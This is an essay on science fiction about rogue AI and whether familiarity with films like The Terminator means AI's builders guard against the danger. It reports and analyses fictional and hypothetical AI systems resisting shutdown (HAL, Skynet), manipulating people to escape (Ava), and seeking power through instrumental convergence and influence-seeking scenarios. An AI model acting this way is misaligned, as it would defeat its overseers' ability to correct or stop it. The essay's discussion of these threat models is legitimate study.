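# Science fiction about dangerous AI and what it leads people to believe about AI's builders

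## What the films made familiar, and what is inferred from it

A rogue AI is an AI system that acts against the wishes of the people responsible for it and that they cannot easily stop. Playwrights, novelists and film-makers have told stories about such machines for about a century, and James Cameron's film *The Terminator* (1984) is now the usual shorthand for AI danger. Some researchers now argue that a real system could escape its makers' control, and several of them work at the companies that build the most advanced ones. The staff of those companies grew up with the same films as everybody else. It is easy to infer that AI's builders (the researchers, engineers and executives who develop advanced systems) and the investors, donors and governments who fund them must therefore understand the risk and guard against it. Whether that follows depends on what people learn from films and what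 they then do about it.

### A century of machines that turn on their makers

In Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), a factory mass-produces artificial workers from organic material, and the workers rebel and exterminate the human race. The play introduced the word "robot", from the Czech *robota*, meaning forced labour. World Literature Today's *Science Fiction Tried to Warn Us about AI. Or Did It?* (2023) treats the plot as a descendant of Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* (1818), whose creature also destroys the man who made it. Isaac Asimov, who began writing robot stories in 1939, complained that he had read this plot far too often, and gave his own robots built-in laws against harming people. He may have exaggerated, since the SF Encyclopedia finds little evidence of such hostility in the magazine stories of the time and cites two, from 1940 and 1941, in which robots sacrifice themselves.

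Hostile AI became the familiar kind in films. HAL 9000, the computer that runs the spacecraft in *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), turns on the crew after they discuss disconnecting it. In *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970), the United States hands its nuclear missiles to a computer, which joins forces with its Soviet counterpart and uses the missiles to make people obey. In *The Terminator*, a military network called Skynet starts a nuclear war. The machines of *The Matrix* (1999) keep humans in capsules and feed them a simulated world. In the smaller-scale *Ex Machina* (2014), a technology executive keeps a robot called Ava locked in his house, and Ava manipulates a visiting programmer to get out. By September 2026, *The AI apocalypse feels closer than ever... Hollywood saw it coming* (Rivers, Nadworny and colleagues, 2026) was presenting the history of killer AI in cinema to NPR's listeners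 as fiction that feels "more real than ever".

These machines have different motives. A pseudonymous writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, skluug, points out that HAL acts because a shutdown would jeopardise the ship's mission, and that Skynet fights back when its operators panic and try to unplug it. Neither hates anybody, but in *The Matrix* one of the machines' agents delivers a heartfelt speech comparing humanity to a plague. A viewer could conclude from HAL or Skynet that a machine may attack people to get on with its job, and from *The Matrix* that machines will come to loathe us. Only the first idea is close to what researchers have in mind.

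### What researchers are worried about

Their starting point is misalignment, a mismatch between the goals an AI system pursues and those its builders or users intended. Suppose a firm builds a system to pick stocks and scores it on the balance of its trading account. The owners also want it to obey the law and stop when told, but the score leaves that out. Suppose the system is also good at planning. Switching it off would stop the balance from growing, so plans that prevent a switch-off score better than plans that allow one. Plans that get it more money and computers score better too, even though nobody programmed the system to seek survival or power.

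Smithsonian Magazine observed that the same reasoning applies if the AI's goal is playing chess or exploring space rather than picking stocks. Instrumental convergence is the claim that very different goals give an AI the same sub-goals, such as avoiding shutdown and gaining resources. It applies only to systems that can make such plans and act on them, and people disagree about how soon, or whether, a given design will be able to. It does not require the AI to be malicious. MIT Technology Review's *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* blames the media for suggesting that the risk must come from machines turning spontaneously hostile. *Facing AI extinction* (2023), a comment piece in New Scientist, compares the risk to the way humans drove many species extinct by outcompeting them for resources, though most of those species had done nothing to provoke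 us.

### The familiarity argument

The familiarity argument, as this report calls it, is that everyone has seen *The Terminator*, so the people making AI must know what they are doing. People usually make it in half a sentence, but it has four steps when spelled out.

1. Nearly everyone, builders included, knows the story of the AI that turns on its makers.
2. Whoever knows the story thinks that something like it is possible.
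3. Whoever thinks it possible understands how it could happen in real systems.
4. Whoever understands how it could happen takes adequate precautions.

Nobody seems to have defended all four steps in print. People make the argument in conversation and in comment threads. For example, one reader commenting on *Why Science Fiction Informs How People Think About Science Facts*, a newsletter post by the political scientist Daniel Drezner, took step four on faith, professing "faith in the foresight of humans" and adding that people without the foresight to control their creations deserve to become their captives.

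The closest published argument to the familiarity argument is in *The Self-Preventing Prophecy*, a 1999 essay by the science fiction writer David Brin. Brin suggests that George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four* helped prevent the future it depicts, because millions of readers resolved to resist it, and that films such as *Dr. Strangelove* and *Fail-Safe* made accidental nuclear war less likely. Brin (2016) later added the film *WarGames* and its effect on Ronald Reagan. The 1999 essay does not discuss rogue AI, and on a close reading it offers little support for the familiarity argument. Brin holds that leaders habitually deceive themselves, and that an open society is saved by other people noticing their mistakes and making a fuss. That theory would fit a frightened public pestering AI companies, but not executives who have been careful ever since they saw a film at fifteen.

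Some people in the industry come closer to claiming the fourth step for themselves. IBM's *Modern solutions could save the day in many AI disaster films* lists safeguards, including hardware with no outside connections and scripts that block any function not on an approved list, and concludes that they could have stopped Skynet. That may be true if Skynet's owners had installed them, but the film's generals wanted the computer connected to the missiles because they had bought it for that purpose. In a remark that appears in Popular Science's *Bill Gates Fears A.I., But A.I. Researchers Know Better*, Elon Musk said that the leading AI companies recognised the danger and believed they could control it, but added that this "remains to be seen".

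The first step is the safest of the four, at least if "knows the story" means only having heard of it. The second fails for some people who know the story but don't think it possible. The journalist Matthew Yglesias, in Slow Boring's *The case for Terminator analogies*, quotes one of them, Edward Grefenstette, then a research scientist at Facebook, who was referring to the *Terminator* films when he told the BBC that an uncontrollable, all-powerful AI was "not going to happen". Yglesias also doubts that most viewers could explain what went wrong with Skynet. People who saw the films once, twenty years ago, remember an android getting into fights, and the part about a computer that resists shutdown happens offscreen. If they missed the mechanism, the third step fails as well. Professional training does not necessarily teach it either. *Facing AI extinction* reports that AI researchers are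 often ignorant of the arguments for extinction risk.

The same piece has an example relevant to the fourth step: a system with a 99 per cent chance of making its owner phenomenally rich and powerful, and a 1 per cent chance of escaping control and killing everyone. The writer thinks many people might choose to deploy it. They would understand the risk, but they would also collect most of the gain while everyone else shared the loss, and films cannot change that incentive.

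Even if each step holds for most builders, the exceptions add up. If we accept the first step outright and assume, purely for illustration, that each of the other three holds for 80 per cent of the builders who got that far, then about 51 per cent (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8) end up taking adequate precautions. That is little comfort if one careless developer is enough to cause a disaster.

### Two other conclusions from the same films

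Some other people who know the same films conclude that AI's builders are reckless. The 2023 essay in World Literature Today quotes a film-maker who complained that nobody seems to remember Skynet, and then disagrees, arguing that the technology world remembers the stories but has embraced their "gee-whiz elements" and ignored the warnings. The essay applies to AI François Truffaut's remark that every film about war ends up being pro-war, since a film can tell its audience not to build something while making it look magnificent. Its best evidence is Mark Zuckerberg's metaverse. The idea comes from Neal Stephenson's novel *Snow Crash* (1992), where the metaverse is a miserable place with a virus that infects users' brains, and Zuckerberg has spent billions trying to build it. This shows that somebody can know a cautionary tale and take it for a product idea, but one case from another technology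 cannot show that AI's builders did the same. A September 2026 commentary in TheWrap instead criticized those who ought to be overseeing the builders, asking why it was taking so long for anyone to act when *Terminator 2* had raised the threat in 1991.

The opposite conclusion is that the danger is mere fiction. The crudest version rejects a claim about AI danger because it sounds like a film plot. The cryptographer Matthew Green came close to this in a question that Drezner set out to answer, when he divided the AI safety community into people worried about biased content and "people who saw Terminator too many times". According to the blogger Alex Wennerberg's *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?* (2026), the technology critic Paris Marx has called the apocalypse scenarios a "science fictional storyline" that hypes the companies' products. The science writer Philip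 Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, likewise calls the destruction of humanity a story that the AI industry has imposed.

A claim's resemblance to a film is not evidence for or against it. H. G. Wells published a novel about a voyage to the moon in 1901, and people landed there in 1969. Some people who reject the danger give other reasons. Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator* argues that AI never had to evolve, so it lacks the survival instinct that leads to a drive to dominate. Instrumental convergence is a direct reply to that, since it derives the avoidance of shutdown from planning rather than instinct. The science fiction writer Ted Chiang told National Geographic that he did not find the extinction argument "plausible in the slightest", and his view is unlikely to come from unfamiliarity with the genre.

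### How a story can affect judgement

All three conclusions assume that films affect what people believe. The availability heuristic, a well-established idea in psychology, may explain how. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described it in 1973: people judge how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. Drezner applies this to AI, arguing that history has very few cases of a technology threatening to end the world, so people who try to imagine one turn to fiction, experts as readily as anyone. He cites a *Financial Times* essay by the investor Ian Hogarth, which draws on *Jurassic Park* in a serious warning about the race to build powerful AI. Drezner is surprised that people don't mention *The Terminator* more often.

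Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI risk, regards the habit as an error of reasoning. He coined the phrase "generalization from fictional evidence" in a 2003 talk, according to LessWrong's *Generalization from fictional evidence*, and developed the idea in an October 2007 essay, *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*. The mistake is to treat an invented story as if it were an observed instance of what happens. Few people think *The Terminator* is a prophecy, but when someone proposes building a very smart AI, others ask whether that led to nuclear war in the film, as if the war had happened on another planet. "The movie is not believed, but it is available", Yudkowsky writes. He admits making the same mistake when he defended a character in a Vernor Vinge novel against the charge of being unimpressive by arguing that the character had lost most of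 his hardware.

The essay argues partly from probability. A forecaster can spread probability over many outcomes and say "I don't know", but a novelist has to choose one line of events and fill it with detail, and each detail makes the whole less likely. Yudkowsky measures this in bits, where one bit of evidence doubles the odds in favour of a claim. He treats the future shown in *The Matrix*, including its capsules, as a 100-bit proposition, with starting odds of about one to 2¹⁰⁰. It would take 98 bits of evidence to bring those odds to one to four, where the idea becomes worth discussing, and another eight to bring them to 64 to one, close to certainty. Nearly all the evidence is needed just to single out the possibility, and someone who opens a conversation with "Will it be like *The Matrix*?" has skipped that step. The figures are only illustrative, but the point bears on the second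 step of the familiarity argument. If a builder thinks rogue AI possible *because* of the films, no evidence supports the belief, and the builder can drop it as soon as a colleague remarks that it was only a film.

Films may also lead people to worry about the wrong dangers. In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that if films and novels shape people's sense of which futures are realistic, we should expect people to overrate the futures that make good stories. He calls this good-story bias. Hardly anyone makes a film in which humanity dies out without warning and leaves no successor, because it would be no fun to watch, but Bostrom thinks this may be much more probable than heroes defeating an army of robots. He suggests correcting for the bias by shifting some belief from dramatic scenarios to dull ones. He presents the bias as a supposition, not a finding, and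 calls the psychology of risk perception "rather messy". If he is right, a builder who has taken the films to heart will watch for robot armies and may pay less attention to undramatic warning signs, such as a stock-picking program that has quietly rented extra servers.

The political scientists J. Furman Daniel and Musgrave (2017), in *Synthetic experiences*, argue more broadly that people who become absorbed in a story don't simply keep its facts and discard its fiction. They build a "synthetic experience" from it, a mental construction that affects later judgement much as memories and textbook knowledge do, and that can even displace facts. Their main example is the thriller writer Tom Clancy. An extract in Lawyers, Guns & Money's *How Tom Clancy Novels Shaped American Foreign Policy* (2018) describes how Senator Dan Quayle cited Clancy's *Red Storm Rising* as proof that anti-satellite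 weapons were useful, and how Reagan read the same novel to prepare for his 1986 summit with Mikhail Gorbachev at Reykjavik. Reagan apparently came away more confident that American conventional forces made nuclear weapons unnecessary. A story can therefore influence decision-makers, but Clancy had made up the war, and his novel's influence did not depend on whether he was right.

It is hard to say how much influence such stories have. *Popular Culture Matters* (Sabaratnam, Hudson and colleagues, 2019), a symposium on Daniel and Musgrave's article, contains several objections to it. Valerie Hudson, a scholar of foreign policy, finds it inadequate to collect public admissions of influence when everyone knows many stories that contradict one another. She quotes Daniel and Musgrave's concession that any single text's influence will probably "prove slight when measured in aggregate terms". She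 adds that a story helps to persuade others only if it is a touchstone, something each person can assume the rest have seen, and that touchstones have become rare. In 2003 the Pentagon had to screen *The Battle of Algiers* because so few officers knew it. *The Terminator* is plainly a touchstone, which makes it a better candidate for real influence than most films. But that influence is difficult to measure because very few people have never heard of the film, which leaves almost no one to compare with those who have.

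### Saying, believing and accepting a cost

The claim that builders "take the danger seriously" can mean that they say the danger is real, that they believe it, or that they give something up to reduce it. The familiarity argument holds only if the last of these is true and the builders' precautions are also adequate, because builders can give up a lot for a precaution that still falls short.

People can warn that AI might kill everyone without believing it. Serazio (2026), in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch*, points out that such a warning also advertises how powerful the technology is. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, resigned and accused the leading laboratories of "gambling with our lives", in a post that drew more than 110 million views. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, publicly backed him, saying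 "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", and put the odds at more than 10 per cent within a decade. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), many readers took this for either a blunder or fear marketing ahead of the company's stock market listing. Axios also noted that influential figures in AI, among them Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on neural networks, had been giving similar odds for years. The view therefore did not originate with the listing, though it could still be good for business.

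Wennerberg accepts that the researchers are sincere and asks why they have such trouble convincing anyone of it. In a long, carefully qualified post, the safety researcher Buck Shlegeris wrote that there was perhaps a 20 per cent chance of AI misalignment ending normal life within a year. Wennerberg says most people who believed this would be out of their minds with fear. Members of the protest group Stop AI don't raise the same doubts about their sincerity, and some have been arrested for chaining themselves to OpenAI's gates. But tone is weak evidence of what someone believes. Surgeons and bomb disposal officers also speak calmly about death, and Wennerberg allows that the researchers may have trained themselves to stay calm.

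The sacrifices people make are better evidence of what they believe. Coxon gave up a job, and Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak more freely. A sacrifice can prove that someone believes in a danger, but it may not reduce that danger, and a resignation may leave a laboratory with one fewer worried employee. Hubinger stayed, and his case bears most directly on the familiarity argument. He says the danger is real, there is no good reason to doubt that he believes it, and he understands the mechanism as well as anyone. He also says Anthropic still has no plan for keeping a superintelligent system under human control.

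## The Terminator: its plot, its builders and the dispute over the comparison

Unlike Hubinger, the people who build Skynet in *The Terminator* and *Terminator 2: Judgment Day* don't know that it could turn on them. The only one the audience gets to know gives up his work on the night he finds out. Anyone who took the films as a guide to AI's real builders would expect them to be unaware of the danger and to stop once somebody told them. People who worry about AI have argued for years, mostly with one another, over whether the films are a better guide to the danger itself.

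### What Skynet is and why it attacks

Both films are mostly chases, and the audience learns about Skynet largely from two short speeches. In the first film Kyle Reese, a soldier from 2029, explains the coming war to Sarah Connor, a young woman whom an android has travelled back in time to kill. He says Cyberdyne Systems built Skynet, a network of defence computers "hooked into everything, trusted to run it all", for America's nuclear command. Skynet became intelligent, "saw all people as a threat", Americans as well as Russians, and decided in a microsecond to exterminate them. The survivors did not know at first who had started the war. Reese does not mention anybody trying to switch the computers off, either in the film or in the same scene of a draft screenplay on the website Movie Script Stuff.

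In *Terminator 2* (1991), a second android, this time on the human side, gives a fuller history of Skynet. Cyberdyne becomes the largest supplier of military computers. The air force fits them to its stealth bombers, which then fly without crews and have a perfect record. Congress passes a bill to fund Skynet, the system goes online on 4 August 1997, and the military takes human decisions out of strategic defence. Skynet learns "at a geometric rate" and becomes self-aware at 2.14 a.m. on 29 August. Its operators panic and try to shut it down. Skynet fires its missiles at Russia, knowing that the Russian counterattack will kill its enemies at home, and three billion people die.

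Congress funds Skynet, a contractor builds it, and nobody tries to shut it down until it has controlled the missiles for 25 days. In Slow Boring, Yglesias concludes from this that designers have to worry about a dangerous system before they build it, because trying to disable it afterwards may set it off. In the first film, nobody suspected anything, so even a quick-witted operator would have been too late.

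The two speeches also give Skynet different reasons for attacking. In Reese's version, Skynet seems to have been ordered to deal with threats and concluded that everybody was one. That is Yglesias's reconstruction, since nobody in the film says what the order was. In the second version, people really are a threat to Skynet because they are trying to shut it down.

### Miles Dyson and other makers

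None of Skynet's builders is a character in the first film. In the second, Miles Dyson is Cyberdyne's director of special projects, a likeable man with a wife and a small son. He is months away from inventing a new kind of microprocessor, working from a smashed chip and a mechanical arm that the company recovered from the first film's android. He once asked where the parts came from, and his employers told him not to ask.

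Sarah Connor goes to Dyson's house to shoot him but can't do it. The android then strips the skin off its forearm, revealing metal that matches the arm in Dyson's laboratory, and tells him about Skynet and the war. Dyson feels sick, according to dialogue collected by Movie Mistakes, and Sarah remarks in her narration that he took it pretty well for a man responsible for three billion deaths. He asks, "How were we supposed to know?" Sarah replies that men like him built the hydrogen bomb. SlashFilm's *James Cameron Wrote The Greatest Anti-AI Scene In Movie History* (2026) describes an audience falling silent at this exchange during a recent screening and predicts that AI executives will one day repeat Dyson's question.

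Dyson offers to resign and destroy his research. The android points out that this is not enough while the parts remain at Cyberdyne, so Dyson helps break into his own laboratory. The police shoot him there, and he holds the detonator long enough for everyone else to get out.

That is about as great a sacrifice as anybody can make. Dyson acts as soon as he learns of the danger, but this gives the familiarity argument only limited support, because he has much stronger evidence than a story. He has seen a machine from the future, and it has told him the date of the disaster, whereas Hubinger has only odds to go on. Dyson also has an excuse that real builders lack. Nobody in his world has made *The Terminator*, but in ours, as skluug points out, the film has been around for decades, so nobody can claim that the threat was unforeseeable.

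His sacrifice only delays Skynet. In *Terminator 3* (2003), a military software developer acquires Cyberdyne's patents and builds it anyway.

Makers in the other well-known films know more than Dyson, and it does them little good.

| Film | Who makes the AI | What they know of the danger | Who tries to stop it, and when |
|---|---|---|---|
| *2001* (1968) | Engineers who never appear | Unknown, but HAL's model is supposed never to have made an error | The crew, after HAL reports a fault that isn't there. One survivor succeeds |
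| *Colossus* (1970) | Charles Forbin and his team, for the US government | Forbin is proud that nobody can interfere with it | Forbin and his colleagues, once it controls the missiles. They fail |
| *Terminator 2* (1991) | Miles Dyson at Cyberdyne | Nothing until the android tells him | Skynet's operators, 25 days after the handover. They fail |
| *Ex Machina* (2014) | Nathan Bateman, with his company's money | He expects his robot to try to escape | Nathan, once Ava is already out of her room. He fails |

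After his machine has taken over, Forbin remarks that scientists ought to have to read *Frankenstein*. Nathan tells his visitor that AIs will one day look back on humans as we look at fossils, and he has arranged the visit to test whether Ava can manipulate a man into letting her out. She succeeds, and the visitor has reprogrammed the locks before Nathan realises it. Nathan knows the story, thinks it possible, understands how it could happen and takes precautions, but he still dies in his own corridor. He is fictional, so his example proves nothing about real executives, but a viewer who wants to draw conclusions about AI's builders from films can choose Nathan as easily as Dyson.

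*Who Makes AI?*, by Cave, Dihal and colleagues, examines how films portray AI scientists and engineers. Of 1,413 high-grossing or prize-winning films from 1920 to 2020, 142 featured AI, and 86 of those showed or mentioned at least one AI scientist or engineer. There were 116 of these characters in all, of which 107 (92 per cent) were male: 88 men, nine corporations run by men, and ten male robots, aliens, animals or AIs. The other nine were seven women, one female alien and a company run by a female emoji. Women make up about 22 per cent of the real AI workforce. The first woman to create an AI in any of these films is Frau Farbissina, in the comedy *Austin Powers* (1997).

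The team classed 38 of the 116 as geniuses, and 37 of those were male. A corporation made the AI in 32 films and a military organisation in ten, so corporate settings like Nathan's are more common in these films than military ones. In 19 films a man builds a human-like AI to satisfy a desire of his own, often to replace someone he has lost. The researchers were studying gender and did not record whether each maker knew that the AI might be dangerous, so we can't tell from their figures how typical Dyson's ignorance is.

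In the interview study *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, experts mentioned *The Terminator* more than any other example and felt that "invisible programmers" were typical of such stories. The programmers are invisible in the first *Terminator* film and in *2001*, but only 56 of the 142 films counted in *Who Makes AI?*, or 39 per cent, have no maker at all. Many viewers may have forgotten the programmers they saw.

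Some of the same researchers think builders pay closer attention. Kerry McInerney, one of the four, told St John's College, Cambridge, that films have "quite a direct influence on scientists and venture capitalists". In a University of Cambridge article, Stephen Cave says technologists such as Elon Musk have modelled themselves on Tony Stark, the inventor hero of *Iron Man*. If so, they took a flattering picture of the inventor from a character who goes on to build a rogue AI in *Avengers: Age of Ultron* (2015). Counting characters can't confirm that films have this effect, and Cave's example concerns the public image of a few famous people.

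### The film-makers and their scientific adviser

At least one working researcher took a lesson from *Terminator 2*, which he had helped to make. Larry Yaeger was studying neural networks at Apple when the film's co-producer asked him to check the script. Yaeger recalls in *T2 and Technology* that it needed few changes, if any. He sketched the design that became Dyson's prototype processor, and he appears in the laboratory scene, where he made up a line about neurons "saturating at their maximum values". During a break he showed Cameron a video of his own research, a simulated world in which creatures with small neural networks evolved by feeding and mating. Cameron fetched Joe Morton, who played Dyson, and told Morton that his character was Yaeger.

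Yaeger was flattered, but he writes that the remark also reminded him how dangerous science had become. He urges researchers to consider the worst possible result of their work and guard against it. He does not think the film's message is to stop, and he did not plan to. He hoped to evolve the equivalent of a sea slug, then a laboratory rat, and finally human-level intelligence "or beyond". He reports that people in his field were debating what controls such work needed, but he does not describe any that he had adopted. It would be unfair to make much of this, because his program had not yet matched a sea slug and hardly needed controls. Still, he was a builder with inside knowledge of the film who sincerely endorsed its warning, and his essay gives no example of him giving anything up because of it.

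Cameron believes that people ignored his warning. "I warned you guys in 1984, and you didn't listen", he told CTV News in 2023, adding that he shared the concerns of leading AI scientists. He named the use of AI in weapons as the main danger, and expected an arms race in which each side builds the technology because "the other guys are for sure going to build it". At other times he has said that a real Skynet would use deepfakes and the loss of privacy. In 2024 he joined the board of Stability AI, a company that makes image generators, saying he wanted to understand the field. SlashFilm regards this as a betrayal of his own film. That seems harsh if he mainly fears autonomous weapons, which Stability AI does not make, but his career does not support the idea that knowing the story keeps people away from the industry.

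Gale Anne Hurd, who produced the first film and wrote it with Cameron, has proposed something like a Hippocratic oath for people who work on AI. She complains that engineering schools do not teach students to think about unintended consequences. Her proposal assumes that real builders are like Dyson in *Terminator 2*, a decent man whom nobody taught to look ahead. An oath would do little to restrain someone like Nathan in *Ex Machina*. Hurd has also joked that Stephen Hawking would have started worrying about AI sooner "if he'd only watched *The Terminator*". The joke is a short version of the familiarity argument, which Hurd has good reason to like as the film's producer.

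### How close the films come to the real worry

Most objections to the comparison are about motive. In March 2021 the journalist Kelsey Piper told Yglesias on the podcast *The Weeds* that AI risk did not look much like *Terminator*, and that stories in which robots "develop a deep loathing for humanity" had damaged efforts to reduce the risk. Sam Harris, interviewing Yudkowsky on his podcast in 2018, dismissed the idea of spontaneously malicious machines as a "cartoon fear", and Yudkowsky agreed that nobody sensible on his side believed in it. skluug, who quotes all of them, replies that they misdescribe the film, because Skynet attacks to protect itself, as both speeches show.

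The confusion is easy to understand, though. In the draft screenplay, Reese describes camps for "orderly disposal", shows Sarah a number burned into his arm, and says that prisoners loaded bodies day and night. Those details recall the Nazi camps, and few people watching them would think of a machine removing obstacles to its goal without emotion.

A more serious gap, which skluug does not deal with, is that neither film gives Skynet a goal beyond survival. Instrumental convergence has to start from some other goal, such as increasing the stock-picking program's account balance. Skynet becomes self-aware and immediately wants to live, as if self-awareness were enough to make it want that. Yaeger finds this plausible. He argues that a learning machine that maps the world will eventually notice its own place on the map, and that a machine trained to run a global defence would be ruthless about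 its own survival. He may be right, but the stock-picking program needs no self-awareness. The Future of Life Institute's *The Top Myths About Advanced AI* complains of articles warning that robots will kill us because they have become "conscious and/or evil". Skynet is conscious but not evil, and a viewer could reasonably conclude that an AI is safe until it becomes conscious.

The AI in the films is less intelligent than the one described in theories of superintelligence. Reese calls Skynet "a new order of intelligence", but skluug concedes that the machines never do anything very clever and that the war is roughly a fair fight, which the humans win. Skynet does invent a time machine, but uses it to send only one gunman to Los Angeles. Researchers who expect superintelligence do not expect a war, because a system much cleverer than its opponents would not start one that it might lose. skluug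 explains that there would be no film if humans had no chance, and concludes that the real risk is "worse than Terminator". The fair fight is still misleading, because it suggests that people could mishandle the technology and recover afterwards with courage and good leadership.

The robots mislead people more than anything else in the films. Skynet has no body in the first two films and needs none to launch a missile, but androids get most of the screen time. The BBC article that quoted Grefenstette also reassured readers that AI systems were a long way from controlling a body. Yglesias rightly calls this a red herring, but the films themselves gave people the idea, and newspapers have reinforced it. The institute says on its page that alarming articles typically come with a picture of "an evil-looking robot carrying a weapon", and a contributor to Edge thought many journalists couldn't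 write about AI without one. Yudkowsky told Harris that people on all sides were tired of seeing the Terminator on every article.

The habit affected the text as well as the pictures. In 2015, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter about building safety into AI. Popular Science's *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence* found the letter remarkably even-handed, contrasted it with the headlines about it, and called the BBC's headline false. skluug's original post did not discuss the robots. After readers pointed this out, skluug called the omission the most glaring hole in the argument.

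Time travel is the part of the plot that matters least to the comparison. As skluug says, people who ask whether AI risk is like *Terminator* are not asking whether a cyborg will come back to murder somebody's mother. But because of time travel, Dyson makes his breakthrough by copying a chip he could not have designed, so he is building something powerful without fully understanding why it works. Engineers today are in a similar position, since they train AI systems and then have to investigate how they work.

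The last difference is speed. The journalist Dylan Matthews, in a Vox article titled "AI disaster won't look like the Terminator. It'll be creepier", contrasted the films with two scenarios by the safety researcher Paul Christiano. In the first, AI systems become very good at whatever people can measure, such as reported crime or quarterly profits. Society gets less of what people actually want and gradually loses the ability to change course. In the second, systems that seek influence spread through the economy and the government until something goes wrong and many of them fail together.

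Matthews took "influence" to mean persuasion. Christiano later explained that he had meant influence over resources in general, with control of the military as a central example, and that the second scenario "really is more like Terminator". skluug also pointed out that Matthews had wrongly described Skynet as a machine that people built to slaughter one another. Someone who appears to be Matthews replied politely under the post and admitted they hadn't seen the film for a while.

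The android's history lesson contains a trace of Christiano's first scenario, which is absent from the films' action scenes. Computers take over the bombers and perform perfectly, so the military gives them the missiles too. People willingly hand over control one step at a time because each step has gone well, and the catastrophe comes only at the end. This account takes up about three sentences of dialogue, which is probably why hardly anyone remembers it.

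Yglesias adds a resemblance that the technical arguments leave out. Sarah Connor thinks she can prevent the war by destroying one laboratory. The third film shows that she is wrong, because the American military and its rivals all want such systems and would fund another laboratory. Yglesias concludes that sabotage and a national ban would both fail, and that somebody has to solve the technical problem of making a powerful AI safe. His reading of the films is fair, but his conclusion is too quick. Rival governments have agreed to limit weapons that each of them wanted, and a treaty on AI would not be the unilateral disarmament he objects to.

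Altogether, the films' backstory comes fairly close to what researchers fear, apart from the sudden awakening. What happens on the screen does not.

### Whether the comparison persuades anybody

A comparison can win people over or put them off whether or not it is accurate. Piper objected partly on these practical grounds, saying that if people think of *Terminator* when they hear about AI risk, they will find the whole subject ridiculous. Some people do. The Week's *Artificial intelligence is silly* dismissed such fears for resembling the film, mocking "Silicon Valley's ludicrous Terminator scenario" after the Google co-founder Sergey Brin had mentioned fears of "sci-fi style sentience" in a public letter.

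skluug draws the opposite conclusion from the same ridicule. People find *Terminator* silly largely because a machine exterminates humanity in it, and that is the very thing a worried researcher has to tell them might happen. If the researcher first promises that the risk is nothing like the film and then describes something that sounds exactly like it, listeners will wonder whether they have misunderstood or whether the researcher is hiding something. It would be better, skluug thinks, to admit with good humour that it sounds crazy and then to insist on it. skluug also hoped to borrow some of the films' popularity, as campaigners for asteroid defence had done in the 1990s.

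The post originally called it "fundamentally dishonest" to deny the likeness for the sake of appearances. skluug withdrew this as too idealistic after readers objected that the denial is often sincere. A person who says "not like *Terminator*" may mean that the danger lies in intelligence, not in armed robots. Another objection was that the effect of the comparison depends on the audience. Officials and engineers are busy and pride themselves on being practical, and they may stop listening when someone mentions a film. Worse, they may decide that the speaker is worried because of the film, and is therefore generalising from fictional evidence.

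Slow Boring has a script that tries to avoid both problems. When someone at a party asks a safety researcher whether the job has to do with the Terminator, the researcher answers "Basically!" and then explains that the worry is about a system that is supposed to plan against threats and decides that humanity is the threat, not about androids with shotguns. This keeps the listener's attention and corrects the most misleading part within a sentence. Yglesias would also welcome more films to refer to, such as a hit version of Asimov's novel *The Caves of Steel*, which would give journalists an excuse to explain why Asimov's laws of robotics would not work.

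His other argument is weaker. He says researchers who see danger should embrace the *Terminator* films because the films annoy researchers who see none. But a comparison can annoy people because it is effective or because it is wrong, and we can't tell which from their annoyance.

Piper, skluug and Yglesias were guessing about audiences, and none of them proposed a test. skluug's readers had only anecdotes, including one from an advocate who had found that the films made the risk feel more real to people, who easily set aside the time travel. One reader suggested running proper trials. A useful trial would give the same explanation of misalignment to three similar groups, tell the first that it is like *Terminator*, tell the second that it is not, and not mention the film to the third. It should measure understanding as well as worry, because the comparison might frighten people but leave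 them thinking that the answer is to stop building robots. It would also need a recent audience, because this argument took place in 2021 and 2022, before most people had talked to a chatbot, and a remark that sounded absurd then may sound different to someone who uses AI at work every day.

The choice of comparison also affects what people believe about the builders. On the podcast, Piper suggested that AI risk is more like Philip Morris, the cigarette company. skluug did not see how this could help anyone picture an AI wiping out humanity, and it is an obscure description of the machine. But it puts the builders in a much worse light than *Terminator 2* does. Dyson did not know what his work would lead to and stopped when he found out, whereas the cigarette companies knew for decades that their product was killing people and went on selling it.

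## An experiment on science fiction and opposition to killer robots

Piper, skluug and Yglesias were guessing about audiences, but two political scientists had already tested one on a narrower question. Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter of the University of Massachusetts Amherst ran an experiment on whether science fiction makes Americans oppose autonomous weapons, meaning weapons that would choose and attack targets without a human decision. *Does Science Fiction Affect Political Fact? Yes and No*, published in *International Studies Quarterly* in 2018, found that it did so only among the keenest viewers of science fiction.

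Many opponents of killer robots object to autonomous weapons even when they work as intended and kill the people their commanders want dead. Someone can therefore oppose these weapons without expecting a rogue AI like Skynet. But both sides of the debate assumed that science fiction films influenced public opinion, which gave Carpenter a reason to check.

### Fear of the label or of the weapon

In November 2012, Human Rights Watch called for a treaty banning autonomous weapons, and the following April a coalition launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots outside Parliament in London. Human Rights Watch relied partly on the Martens clause in the Hague Conventions on the laws of war. Where those laws have no specific rule, the clause still protects people through, among other things, "the requirements of the public conscience". The group had only anecdotes as evidence of what the public conscience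 required, so in 2013 Carpenter had YouGov poll 1,000 Americans, matched to the population on characteristics such as age, income and party.

Carpenter reported in openDemocracy's *How scared are people of “killer robots” and why does it matter?* that 26 per cent supported the weapons, 18 per cent were unsure and 55 per cent were opposed, including nearly 40 per cent who were strongly opposed. Soldiers, veterans and their families were more opposed than the general public, and troops on active duty were the most opposed.

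She also asked people to explain their answers in their own words. In the half of the comments she had sorted by then, opponents most often said that a machine could not match a human's judgement of a situation. Others mentioned accountability, empathy or the chance of error, and many simply called the idea frightening. Very few people brought up science fiction, though one undecided respondent thought the idea sounded like "the terminator in real life". This is some evidence against the influence of films, but people don't always know where their opinions came from. If films leave behind something like a memory, as Daniel and Musgrave think, a person who learned to distrust machines from HAL may not mention the film when explaining their opinion.

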